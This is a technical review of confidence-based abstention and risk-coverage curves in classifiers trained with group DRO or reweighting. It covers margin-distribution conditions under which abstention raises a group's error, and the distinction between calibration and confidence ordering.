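# Confidence-based abstention and risk-coverage curves in models trained for worst-group performance

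## Abstaining classifiers and training for the worst group

A selective classifier abstains when its confidence in a prediction falls below a threshold. In many applications, the input then goes to a person or a second model, which is called deferral. Worst-group training focuses on the part of the data with the most error, so that a good average cannot make up for failure on a rare kind of patient or photograph. A hospital could reasonably want both, but whether they help each other needs to be tested, because abstention depends on how confidence ranks the predictions, and a new training objective changes both the predictions and their ranking.

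### Confidence, coverage and selective risk

The reject option was already some sixty years old when Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought it to deep networks. In their notation a selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$. The function $f$ predicts a label, and $g$ returns 1 if the prediction goes out and 0 if the classifier abstains. Usually $g$ compares a confidence score $\kappa(x)$ with a threshold $\tau$ and returns 1 when $\kappa(x) \ge \tau$. Two quantities then describe what happens at each threshold:

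$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P\big(\kappa(x) \ge \tau\big)$$

$$\text{selective risk}(\tau) = P\big(f(x) \ne y \mid \kappa(x) \ge \tau\big)$$

Coverage is the share of inputs that get a prediction, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. Selective accuracy is one minus selective risk. At full coverage, selective risk is the ordinary error rate. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as $\tau$ varies.

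Most work uses the largest class score from the network's final (softmax) layer as the confidence score. In a binary task with score $p$ for the positive class, that is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, so it runs from 0.5 to 1. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that the scores need not be accurate probabilities. The curve depends only on their order, so a model that is badly overconfident everywhere can still have a good one. The choice of score can still matter a lot. At 60% coverage on the image dataset ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv measured 10% error with the largest softmax score and more than 20% with an alternative that estimates uncertainty from repeated randomized passes through the network. More elaborate methods have not clearly displaced the simple score. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) ran 18 methods on 44 datasets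 and found no single winner.

Ten invented test examples are enough to draw a curve by hand. The table lists them from most to least confident, and each row gives the result of keeping that example and everything above it.

| Examples kept | Confidence of the last one kept | Its prediction | Coverage | Errors among those kept | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | correct | 0.1 | 0 | 0.00 |
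| 2 | 0.97 | correct | 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.95 | wrong | 0.3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.91 | correct | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.88 | correct | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.82 | correct | 0.6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.76 | wrong | 0.7 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.69 | correct | 0.8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.61 | wrong | 0.9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.54 | wrong | 1.0 | 4 | 0.40 |

A risk-coverage curve plots coverage on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical. Abstaining more often lowers coverage, so its effect reads from right to left, and a useful curve falls in that direction. In this example, risk falls from 0.40 to 0.17 as coverage drops to 0.6. It then climbs back to 0.33, because further abstention removes correct answers while the error made with 0.95 confidence remains, and it reaches zero only when that error is removed too. Real curves on well-behaved data are smoother. For a network on CIFAR-10, a set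 of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv report 5.7% error at 98% coverage, 1.5% at 85% and 0.9% at 79%.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which for a finite test set is the average of the selective risks at all coverages. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that this area is a weighted error rate. An error on input $x$ has weight $-\ln(1-G(x))$, where $G(x)$ is the share of inputs whose confidence is no higher than that of $x$. An error near the bottom of the ranking has almost no weight, and one at the 99th percentile counts 4.6 times as much as in the plain error rate. In the ten-example table, the area is 0.222, and the single error at confidence 0.95 contributes 0.143 of it.

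A lower area under the risk-coverage curve is better, but curves with similar areas can have very different shapes. Suppose one model makes four errors in ten predictions, and they are its four least confident. Its risk falls from 0.40 to zero as coverage drops to 0.6, and its area is 0.113. Another model makes one error in ten, on its fourth most confident prediction. Its risk rises from 0.10 to 0.25 as coverage drops to 0.4, and its area is 0.110. The areas are nearly equal, but abstention helps the first model and harms the second over most of the range. The area also pools all inputs, so a larger group whose error falls with abstention can mask a smaller group whose error rises.

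### Spurious correlation, and what the average conceals

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in most of the training data but is unrelated to what the label means. The standard teaching example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A rule that used only the background would therefore get 95% of the training images right but every waterbird on land wrong.

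Standard training pushes a network partway toward that rule, because the background is an easy feature that lowers the loss on nearly every image, and the exceptions are few enough to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network this way that classified all its training images correctly, including those in the rarest group. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group.

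Average accuracy can hide failure on a small group. Label and background define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Sagawa and colleagues weight the test average by training proportions, so even total failure on that group would lower it by only 1.2 points. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, make the same point more generally: a 1% test error can mean that a classifier gets an entire minority group wrong. The problem also occurs in medical imaging. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers in the images. They add that validation and test sets often contain the same correlation as the training set, so a model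 can maintain a high average through every routine check before deployment.

### Three training objectives

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on group $g$, and let $n_g$ of the $n$ training examples belong to that group. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all examples:

$$\min_\theta \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta)$$

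Reweighted training replaces the natural proportions with weights $w_g$ fixed in advance:

$$\min_\theta \sum_g w_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

With equal weights on the four Waterbirds groups, waterbirds on land count for 25% of the loss instead of 1.2%. Drawing each group equally often during training has the same effect in expectation. Subsampling, a cruder method, discards examples from the larger groups until all groups match the smallest in size.

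Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) leaves the weights open and minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

Here $q$ ranges over all sets of non-negative weights that sum to one. The two forms agree because no mixture of groups can have a higher average loss than the worst single group. The second form is the useful one for computation, since it turns the problem into a contest between $\theta$, which lowers the weighted loss, and $q$, which raises it. Each training step in the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues moves both a little:

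1. Compute the current loss of each group, in practice from a small batch of examples.
2. Multiply each group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta \times \text{loss}_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step on $\theta$ to reduce the loss weighted by the new $q$.

An earlier version of the method picked the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their gradual update adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. Training requires a group label for every example, but the model doesn't need one to make predictions.

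The step size decides how far group DRO departs from even weighting. Take two groups that start at weight 0.5 each, and hold their losses fixed at 0.2 and 1.2. With $\eta = 0.01$, the first step multiplies the weights by 1.002 and 1.012, and after normalizing the harder group has 0.5025. Repeated steps multiply the ratio of the two weights by $\exp(\eta \times 1.0)$ each time, so after $T$ steps the harder group has weight

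$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta T}}$$

| Steps | Harder group's weight, η = 0.01 | Harder group's weight, η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 250 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

After 500 steps, the first run is training almost entirely on the harder group, while the second is still fairly close to an even split. Both would be described as "group DRO" in a paper's methods section. Published values of $\eta$ vary at least this much. One baseline in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses $\eta = 0.01$ in its group DRO stage, whereas *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) fixed $\eta$ at 0.1. In the example, a value of 0.1 would bring the harder group's weight to 0.99 in 50 steps.

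Giving a group extra weight during training tends to lower its loss, which then reduces the incentive to favor that group. In a large network the incentive can disappear, because once the network fits every training example, all the group losses are near zero and the worst is no worse than the average. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognize blond hair and blond men are rare. With ordinary settings, ERM and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. Group DRO needed strong regularization, which keeps the network from fitting the training set perfectly. A heavy penalty on large parameter values raised its worst-group score to 86.7%, while ERM under the same penalty got 37.8%. Stopping training early had a similar effect. They also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, with $C$ a constant to tune, to give more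 weight to small groups, which overfit more easily.

Some robust objectives don't need group labels to define the worst case. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), as *Contextures* (2025) defines it, is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and ten examples, it is the average of the two highest losses. Objectives based on a divergence ball are broader. The ball contains every distribution within a set distance of the training distribution, and training minimizes the loss under the worst of them. Both kinds of objective emphasize examples with high loss, which may be members of a neglected group or simply blurred or mislabelled images. Sagawa and colleagues objected that using large balls guards against implausible distributions and makes models too pessimistic, so they restricted the worst case to mixtures of known groups.

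### Group DRO against simple reweighting

In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned all three objectives over the same range of penalties and stopping times, and also gave group DRO the size adjustment. They used the two image sets and MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another and negation words such as "never" are the misleading cue. The table gives average test accuracy, then worst-group test accuracy, in percent.

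| Dataset | ERM | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

On the two image sets, reweighting of any kind produces most of the gain, and group DRO adds a few points. But on MultiNLI, equal weighting did worse than no weighting. Theory allows both outcomes. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex in the parameters, some fixed set of weights yields the group DRO solution. They also give a small counterexample with a non-convex loss, which neural networks also have, where no fixed weights yield that solution.

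Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison with more even tuning and found that group balancing matched group DRO, within error bars, on Waterbirds, CelebA and the online-comment dataset CivilComments. MultiNLI was again the exception, where group DRO scored 78.0% and reweighting scored 69.6%. They concluded that group labels matter most for choosing among trained models. When they selected models by average validation accuracy, group DRO's worst-group accuracy dropped by 14.9 points on average.

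Work from 2025 and 2026 has not overturned the earlier findings. Group DRO remains a standard baseline. Delzer and Bender describe it as often considered state of the art, but note that independent benchmarks report mixed results and sometimes find ERM just as good. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) compares group DRO with reweighting on six image datasets. Group DRO's minority-group accuracy is 1.7 to 2.8 points higher on four of them and less than a point lower on the other two. With three random seeds per result, this is a modest advantage at best. Group labels made a larger difference in the same experiments. On Waterbirds, CVaR, which does not use them, reached 67.7%, compared with 67.4% for ERM, 75.0% for reweighting and 76.7% for group DRO.

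The choice of groups matters more than the choice between group DRO and balanced resampling. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained 306 models on four datasets, including chest X-rays and CivilComments, and varied the grouping while keeping the rest of the set-up as constant as they could. Groups that combined the label with the misleading attribute helped. Groups based on a different attribute often left the model worse than ERM, even where ERM showed a clear accuracy gap between those groups. Group DRO and balanced resampling gave similar results throughout. A plausible explanation from Alloula and colleagues is that both methods can only change the proportions of the given groups in training, so neither can restore the balance if the groups do not separate examples that follow the spurious pattern from those that break it.

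## When error rises as a model abstains more

Group DRO and reweighting change how often a model is right in each group. Whether abstention then lowers a group's error depends on how the model's confidence is distributed over right and wrong answers. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) derives conditions under which error falls, or rises, along the whole curve as the model abstains more.

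### The margin distribution

The margin of a prediction is its confidence if the prediction is correct and minus its confidence if it is wrong. For this to work, confidence has to start at zero, where the model is completely unsure. In binary tasks, Jones and colleagues therefore use half the log-odds of the predicted class:

$$\kappa(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the larger of the two class scores. A score of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0. A score of 0.95 gives a confidence of 1.47, so the margin is 1.47 if the prediction is right and −1.47 if it is wrong.

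With threshold $\tau$, the model abstains on every input whose margin lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution function of the margin, so that $F(m)$ is the share of inputs with a margin of at most $m$. The errors that survive the threshold make up a share $F(-\tau)$ of all inputs, and the surviving correct predictions a share $1-F(\tau)$. Coverage is the sum of the two, and selective accuracy is

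$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}$$

The ten invented predictions used earlier to draw a risk-coverage curve illustrate the formula. Four are errors, with margins of −1.47, −0.58, −0.22 and −0.08. A threshold of 0.7 leaves one error and five correct predictions, so selective accuracy is 5/6 and risk is 0.17, as in the table at 60% coverage.

Each group has its own margin distribution and so its own risk-coverage curve. All groups share the same threshold, so a threshold that keeps 80% of inputs overall may keep a much larger share of one group than of another.

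Jones and colleagues prove in their Lemma 8 that transforming the margin by a strictly increasing function $T$ leaves the curve unchanged if $T$ is also odd, meaning that $T(-m) = -T(m)$. Such a function keeps the order of the confidences and never turns an error into a correct answer. The log-odds therefore give the same curve as the simpler $\hat p - 0.5$, although a histogram of the margins looks quite different on the two scales.

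### What the deferred slice has to contain

Abstaining raises a model's risk, its error rate on the predictions it keeps, exactly when the predictions it withholds have a lower error rate than the ones it keeps. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 10 of them wrong, and abstains on the 20 it is least confident about. If those 20 contain 4 errors, 6 remain among 80 predictions and risk falls from 10% to 7.5%. If they contain only 1 error, 9 remain and risk rises to 11.25%. Risk stays at 10% if they contain 2 errors, the average number in 20 predictions drawn at random.

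The same holds for an arbitrarily thin slice. Let $f$ be the density of the margin. Raising the threshold slightly above $\tau$ removes errors in proportion to $f(-\tau)$ and correct predictions in proportion to $f(\tau)$, so the error rate in the slice is

$$\frac{f(-\tau)}{f(-\tau)+f(\tau)}$$

Jones and colleagues compare the two rates of removal directly. In their Lemma 2, selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if, for every $\tau \ge 0$,

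$$\frac{f(-\tau)}{F(-\tau)} \;\ge\; \frac{f(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)}$$

The left side is the fraction of the remaining errors that a small increase in the threshold removes, per unit of threshold, and the right side is the same fraction for correct predictions. Abstaining more reduces error as long as the left side is larger.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) reports error counts that allow the same check on a real image classifier, which makes 708 errors on 10,000 test images. The paper compares several confidence scores on this classifier. One is the entropy of the class scores, which is low when the model puts nearly all its weight on one class. Another combines three signals. Subtracting the reported error counts from one another gives the error rate in each deferred slice.

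| Coverage falls | Entropy: error in slice | Entropy: risk afterwards | Three signals: error in slice | Three signals: risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 90% | 42.7% | 3.1% | 42.2% | 3.2% |
| 90% to 80% | 18.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| 80% to 70% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| 70% to 50% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 3.9% | 0.7% |

Each slice removed contains proportionally more errors than what remains, so both curves fall throughout. They are nearly identical at 90% coverage, but at 50% the entropy score leaves 8 errors and the three-signal score leaves 34. The classifier makes the same mistakes in both cases, so this gap comes only from how the two scores rank the examples.

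The local condition also constrains where a rise can begin. If the margin has a continuous, positive density at zero, about half of the first predictions removed are wrong, because $f(-\tau)$ and $f(\tau)$ are equal at $\tau = 0$. Binary classifiers with smoothly spread scores behave this way even when they are badly calibrated, because they give opposite answers to inputs scored just above and just below 0.5, and about half of those answers are right. Removing predictions with 50% error lowers the risk of any model that is right more than half the time. Risk can therefore rise only after an initial fall, though the fall may be too small to notice if few predictions lie near 0.5.

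### Left-log-concavity and the 50% line

Checking the local condition at every threshold requires the whole margin distribution, but Jones and colleagues found a broad family of distributions for which full-coverage accuracy alone determines the direction of the curve. This family, which they call left-log-concave, contains the distributions for which the logarithm of $F$ is concave everywhere to the left of the mean. Equivalently, the ratio $f(m)/F(m)$ never increases as $m$ moves right towards the mean. The left tail must therefore thin out at least as fast as an exponential curve. Gaussian, uniform and beta distributions all qualify, as does an equal mixture of two Gaussians with the same variance, even when they are far enough apart to form two humps.

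Jones and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that, for symmetric and left-log-concave margin distributions, raising the threshold never lowers selective accuracy if accuracy at full coverage is at least 50%, and never increases it otherwise.

The proof uses the local condition. If the margin is symmetric about $\mu$, correct predictions disappear at the rate $f(\tau)/(1-F(\tau))$, which equals $f(m)/F(m)$ at the mirror-image point $m = 2\mu-\tau$. Errors disappear at the rate given by the same ratio at $m = -\tau$. When accuracy is at least 50%, $\mu \ge 0$, so $-\tau$ is at or to the left of the mirror-image point. Left-log-concavity makes the ratio at least as large there, so errors disappear at least as fast as correct predictions. A short extra step covers thresholds below $\mu$, where the mirror-image point lies to the right of the mean. When accuracy is below 50%, the inequality reverses.

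Gaussian margins with unit variance give a sense of the size of the effect. The figures follow from the formula for $A(\tau)$.

| Threshold τ | Mean −0.5: coverage | Mean −0.5: accuracy | Mean 1: coverage | Mean 1: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 31% | 100% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 76% | 91% |
| 1 | 38% | 18% | 52% | 96% |
| 2 | 7% | 9% | 16% | 99% |

For these margins, a prediction made with confidence exactly $t$ is correct with probability $1/(1+e^{-2\mu t})$. If the mean $\mu$ is 1, this probability rises from 50% at $t = 0$ to 88% at $t = 1$. If the mean is −0.5, it falls from 50% to 27% over the same range, so more confident predictions are more likely to be wrong.

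Suppose half of the inputs come from a group with mean margin 2 and half from a group with mean margin −0.5, and both groups' margins are Gaussian with unit variance. Proposition 1 applies to each group and also to the pooled distribution, since it is an equal mixture of two Gaussians. As $\tau$ goes from 0 to 1, overall accuracy rises from 64% to 75%, while the weaker group's accuracy falls from 31% to 18%. Jones and colleagues offer this kind of mixture as an explanation for their results on CelebA, where ERM was wrong on more than half of the worst group and abstention raised that group's error further.

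Real margins are rarely symmetric, and Proposition 2 extends the analysis to skewed ones. It starts from a density $h$ that is symmetric about zero, centers it at $\mu$ and tilts it:

$$f(m) = 2\,h(m-\mu)\,G\big(\alpha(m-\mu)\big)$$

$G$ is the cumulative distribution function of another distribution symmetric about zero. A positive $\alpha$ moves weight to the right, towards confident correct answers, and a negative $\alpha$ moves it to the left. If selective accuracy rises with the threshold for the symmetric version, it also rises for any right-skewed version. If it falls for the symmetric version, it also falls for any left-skewed version.

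Neither proposition covers a group where the model is right more than half the time but the margins are left-skewed. Jones and colleagues found this case in the worst groups of Waterbirds and a chest X-ray dataset under ERM, where the margins had skewness of −0.30 and −0.33. Accuracy in both groups rose and then declined as coverage fell. They left open which properties of a margin distribution lead to this reversal.

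Group DRO usually raises the worst group's accuracy well above 50%, which would be enough for abstention to help every group if the margin distributions were symmetric and left-log-concave. When error still rises with abstention after group DRO, as in a later experiment on toxicity detection, the margins must depart from that shape. Usually their distribution is asymmetric, with many confident errors on its left side.

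Error can also rise with abstention when the distribution is symmetric but has heavy tails. By a converse of Proposition 1, a symmetric distribution must be left-log-concave if selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises for any shifted copy with at least 50% accuracy. Student's $t$ distribution with two degrees of freedom is bell-shaped, but its tails are too heavy for it to be left-log-concave. When it is centered at 2, risk falls from 9.2% at full coverage to 5.4% at 53% coverage, then rises to 8.2% at 23% and 12.7% at 11%. Far from the center, the two tails have nearly equal density, so very confident predictions are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

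Lemma 8 gives a reason for caution when reading skew from a histogram. Gaussian margins with mean 1 are symmetric on the log-odds scale. Replotted as $\hat p - 0.5$, the same margins bunch up on the right and trail off to the left, yet error still falls as the model abstains more. The direction of the risk-coverage curve depends on the ratio of errors to correct predictions at each level of confidence, not on skew on one scale, and rescaling the margins by an odd, increasing function doesn't change that ratio.

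### The floor set by confident errors

Suppose a share $e$ of all inputs consists of errors so confident that no threshold in use removes them. At coverage $c$, the model still makes at least those errors, so

$$\text{selective risk} \ge \frac{e}{c}$$

With $e = 0.05$, risk can't go below 5% at full coverage, 10% at half coverage or 20% at quarter coverage. This minimum rises because abstention removes correct answers while the same wrong answers remain.

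A hypothetical mixture shows how the curve meets this floor. In it, 95% of inputs have Gaussian margins with mean 2 and variance 1, and the other 5% are errors with a margin of exactly −5.

| Threshold τ | Coverage | Selective risk | Floor e/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 85% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 52% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 24.9% | 24.9% |

The model is almost 93% accurate at full coverage. Abstention helps at first by removing ordinary errors with confidence near zero, and risk reaches its minimum of 5.8% at about 91% coverage. As coverage falls further, risk rises because the newly deferred inputs have a lower error rate than those that remain. By 52% coverage, nearly all the remaining errors come from the confident 5%. Removing them would require a threshold above 5, at which the model would answer only about one input in 800.

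Small language models show a similar pattern. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general and medical questions. To compute semantic entropy, one of their scores, they sampled several answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing and measured how spread out the answers were across the groups. If a model repeats the same wrong answer every time, its entropy is zero, just as it would be if the model repeated the right answer. With Qwen3 4B on trivia questions, many right and wrong answers scored zero, so a threshold could only keep or drop all of them together.

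Phillips and colleagues call this result a "risk floor." On biomedical questions, no entropy-based score brought the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model's error to 15% or below at any useful coverage. Thresholds tuned for a strict error target missed it by a wide margin on test data. They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer would be correct. Combining the classifier with entropy lowered the floor because the classifier gave different scores to answers with the same entropy score. The experiments cover only short factual answers and small models, so they don't establish how high the floor is in current frontier systems.

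*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a much more extreme reversal. Cacioli gave 20 language models 524 test items and asked them whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it, which together gave a four-level confidence scale. DeepSeek-R1 answered 85.3% of the items correctly, but its accuracy was 55.1% on its most confident 30% of answers and 11.3% on its most confident 10%. It kept only 18.1% of its answers, and just a quarter of those were right, compared with 98.6% of the ones it withdrew. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all its answers and was equally accurate on those it kept and those it withdrew, so its risk-coverage curve was flat.

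With only four levels, there is no smooth density around zero, and risk can rise from the first deferral. Cacioli's study shows that high accuracy at full coverage does not guarantee a usable confidence ranking, though it covers one benchmark and one way of asking, and a model may have misread the keep-or-withdraw question. In image and text classifiers, the problem tends to concentrate in particular groups. Jones and colleagues report on the Stanford AI Lab blog that both confidence scores they tested were disproportionately overconfident on errors in the worst groups.

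### Calibration is a different property from ordering

Calibration concerns whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $n$ predictions into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Abstention lowers risk only if errors tend to have lower confidence than correct answers, and ECE doesn't measure that. Two hypothetical models with the same 8% error rate illustrate the difference. The first assigns a confidence of 0.7 to 800 predictions, of which 95% are correct, and 0.6 to another 200, of which 80% are correct. Its ECE is $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.24$, which is very poor, but deferring the 200 less confident predictions cuts its risk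 from 8% to 5%. The second assigns a confidence of 0.92 to every prediction and is right 92% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Because its confidence never varies, it can only defer inputs at random, which leaves its expected risk at 8%.

Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, give a similar example with weather forecasts. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always predicts a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but useless. A second forecaster predicts 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is always right on those days. On the other 1%, the forecaster says 49% when the true frequency is 51%, or the reverse. The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, but Feng and colleagues show that using the second forecaster's predictions is never worse than using the first's, whatever the decision. Abstaining on the 1% of uncertain days would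 also remove every error.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) explains that, in finite samples, an uninformative forecaster who always predicts the base rate can get a lower measured ECE than one who reports the true probability for each case.

Recalibrating a model after training doesn't change its risk-coverage curve if the order of confidences is strictly preserved. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a model's curve with that of a perfect ordering, which defers every error before any correct answer. For a model with 10% error, the perfect curve reaches zero risk at 90% coverage. The paper attributes the gap between the two curves to several sources, including label noise, limits of the model and ranking mistakes. Recalibration that preserves the order can't reduce the ranking mistakes.

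The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's class scores (logits) by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This preserves the order of confidences when there are two classes, but Rabanser and Papernot point out that it can shift the order slightly when there are more, because the conversion also depends on the scores of the other classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced ECE but left the distance from the perfect curve almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance most, because averaging can move individual predictions up or down the confidence ranking.

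When a model abstains, calibration among the remaining predictions can also improve while their accuracy gets worse. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) reports a case of this on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells. A rule trained to select predictions for better calibration tended to reject the more confident ones.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) studied models that predict 25 medical conditions from intensive-care patients' records and chest X-rays. Performance often deteriorated under abstention even though overall expected calibration error (ECE) was low. Giving more weight to rare positive cases during training raised one model's ECE from 2.08 to 4.88, but also raised its average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) under abstention from 0.705 to 0.764. Temperature scaling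 lowered ECE slightly and left AUROC under abstention at 0.705. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it, so these results don't translate directly into error rates. AUROC under abstention also varied widely between conditions.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the deterioration to miscalibration that differs by class. Such miscalibration can also disrupt how predictions are ordered by confidence. If a model is overconfident on one class and underconfident on another, errors from the first receive higher confidence than correct answers from the second, and a single threshold defers the wrong inputs.

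Perfect calibration at every confidence level guarantees that pooled risk never rises as the model abstains more. Predictions with confidence 0.7 are wrong 30% of the time, and those with higher confidence are wrong less often. The guarantee doesn't extend to individual groups, as another invented example shows.

| Stated confidence | All inputs: correct | Minority group: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 810 of 900 | 20 of 40 |
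| 0.7 | 70 of 100 | 28 of 40 |

The model's overall ECE is zero, and abstaining on every input with confidence 0.7 lowers its risk from 12% to 10%. In the minority group, the same threshold raises risk from 40% to 50%. The model is right on most of the group's inputs at full coverage, but its errors there are concentrated among its confident predictions. The overall ECE doesn't reveal this because it averages those predictions with the 860 majority inputs at the same confidence level.

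## Five datasets under standard training and under group DRO

Whether abstention helps a group depends on the group's margin distribution, which has to be measured for trained classifiers. Jones and colleagues (ICLR 2021) measured these distributions on five datasets, first with standard training and then with group DRO. Earlier work on abstention had mostly reported average accuracy, but they examined how abstention affects each group separately and whether training for the worst group changes that effect.

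### Datasets, models and confidence scores

In each dataset, an attribute is spuriously correlated with the label. Each combination of label and attribute forms a group, so each dataset has four groups, except MultiNLI, which has six because it has three labels.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute | Smallest group in training | Its share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 |
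| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land | 56 of 4,795 |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Support device in the X-ray | Fluid, no device | 5,467 of 112,100 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Toxic, with a mention | 2,446 of 269,038 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | Entailment with negation | 1,521 of 206,175 |

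Doctors treat fluid around the lung (pleural effusion) with a chest drain, so many patients already have one by the time of the X-ray. A network can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid, and it then misses patients who have fluid but no drain. Those patients matter most, because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. Jones and colleagues made CheXpert-device from a larger public collection, CheXpert. They made the shortcut stronger than in the original data by subsampling the training set until the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of examples.

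In CivilComments, several annotators judged each online comment, and a comment counts as toxic if at least half of them judged it toxic. Comments that mention Christianity are mostly non-toxic, so a classifier tends to miss the toxic ones among them. In four of the five datasets, the smallest group is usually also the worst group. The exception is MultiNLI, where standard models tend to do worst on neutral sentence pairs with negation words, although entailment pairs with negation words are rarer.

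Jones and colleagues used pretrained ResNet-50 networks for CelebA and Waterbirds, a DenseNet-121 for the X-rays, and BERT, a pretrained language model, for the two text datasets. They trained every model to classify every input and added the abstention rule afterwards. No model received the group labels of test examples.

Their main confidence score, softmax response, is the half log-odds of the predicted class. With $k$ classes, the score becomes

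$$\kappa(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(k-1)$$

The added constant makes confidence zero when all $k$ classes have the same score. For MultiNLI, that requires a three-way tie, which is rarer than a two-way tie, so few margins lie near zero.

The second score, Monte Carlo dropout, measures how stable a prediction is when dropout randomly switches off parts of the network. The network first predicts a label without dropout, then scores that label in ten passes with dropout. Confidence is $1/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the ten scores, so a wrong prediction gets high confidence if its score barely changes between passes.

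### Standard training: a better average, an unreliable worst group

Under ERM, average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. The worst group followed three different patterns.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell as coverage fell, so the model's more confident answers about that group were more often wrong. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose over some ranges of coverage and fell over others. According to the Stanford AI Lab summary of the study, it rose by no more than 10 points on any of these three datasets until coverage became so low that the estimates were based on few predictions.

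MultiNLI was the only dataset where the worst group improved consistently, and it improved slowly. As average coverage fell from 100% to 50%, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Abstention cut the worst group's error rate by about two sevenths and the other group's by nearly four fifths. The accuracy gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

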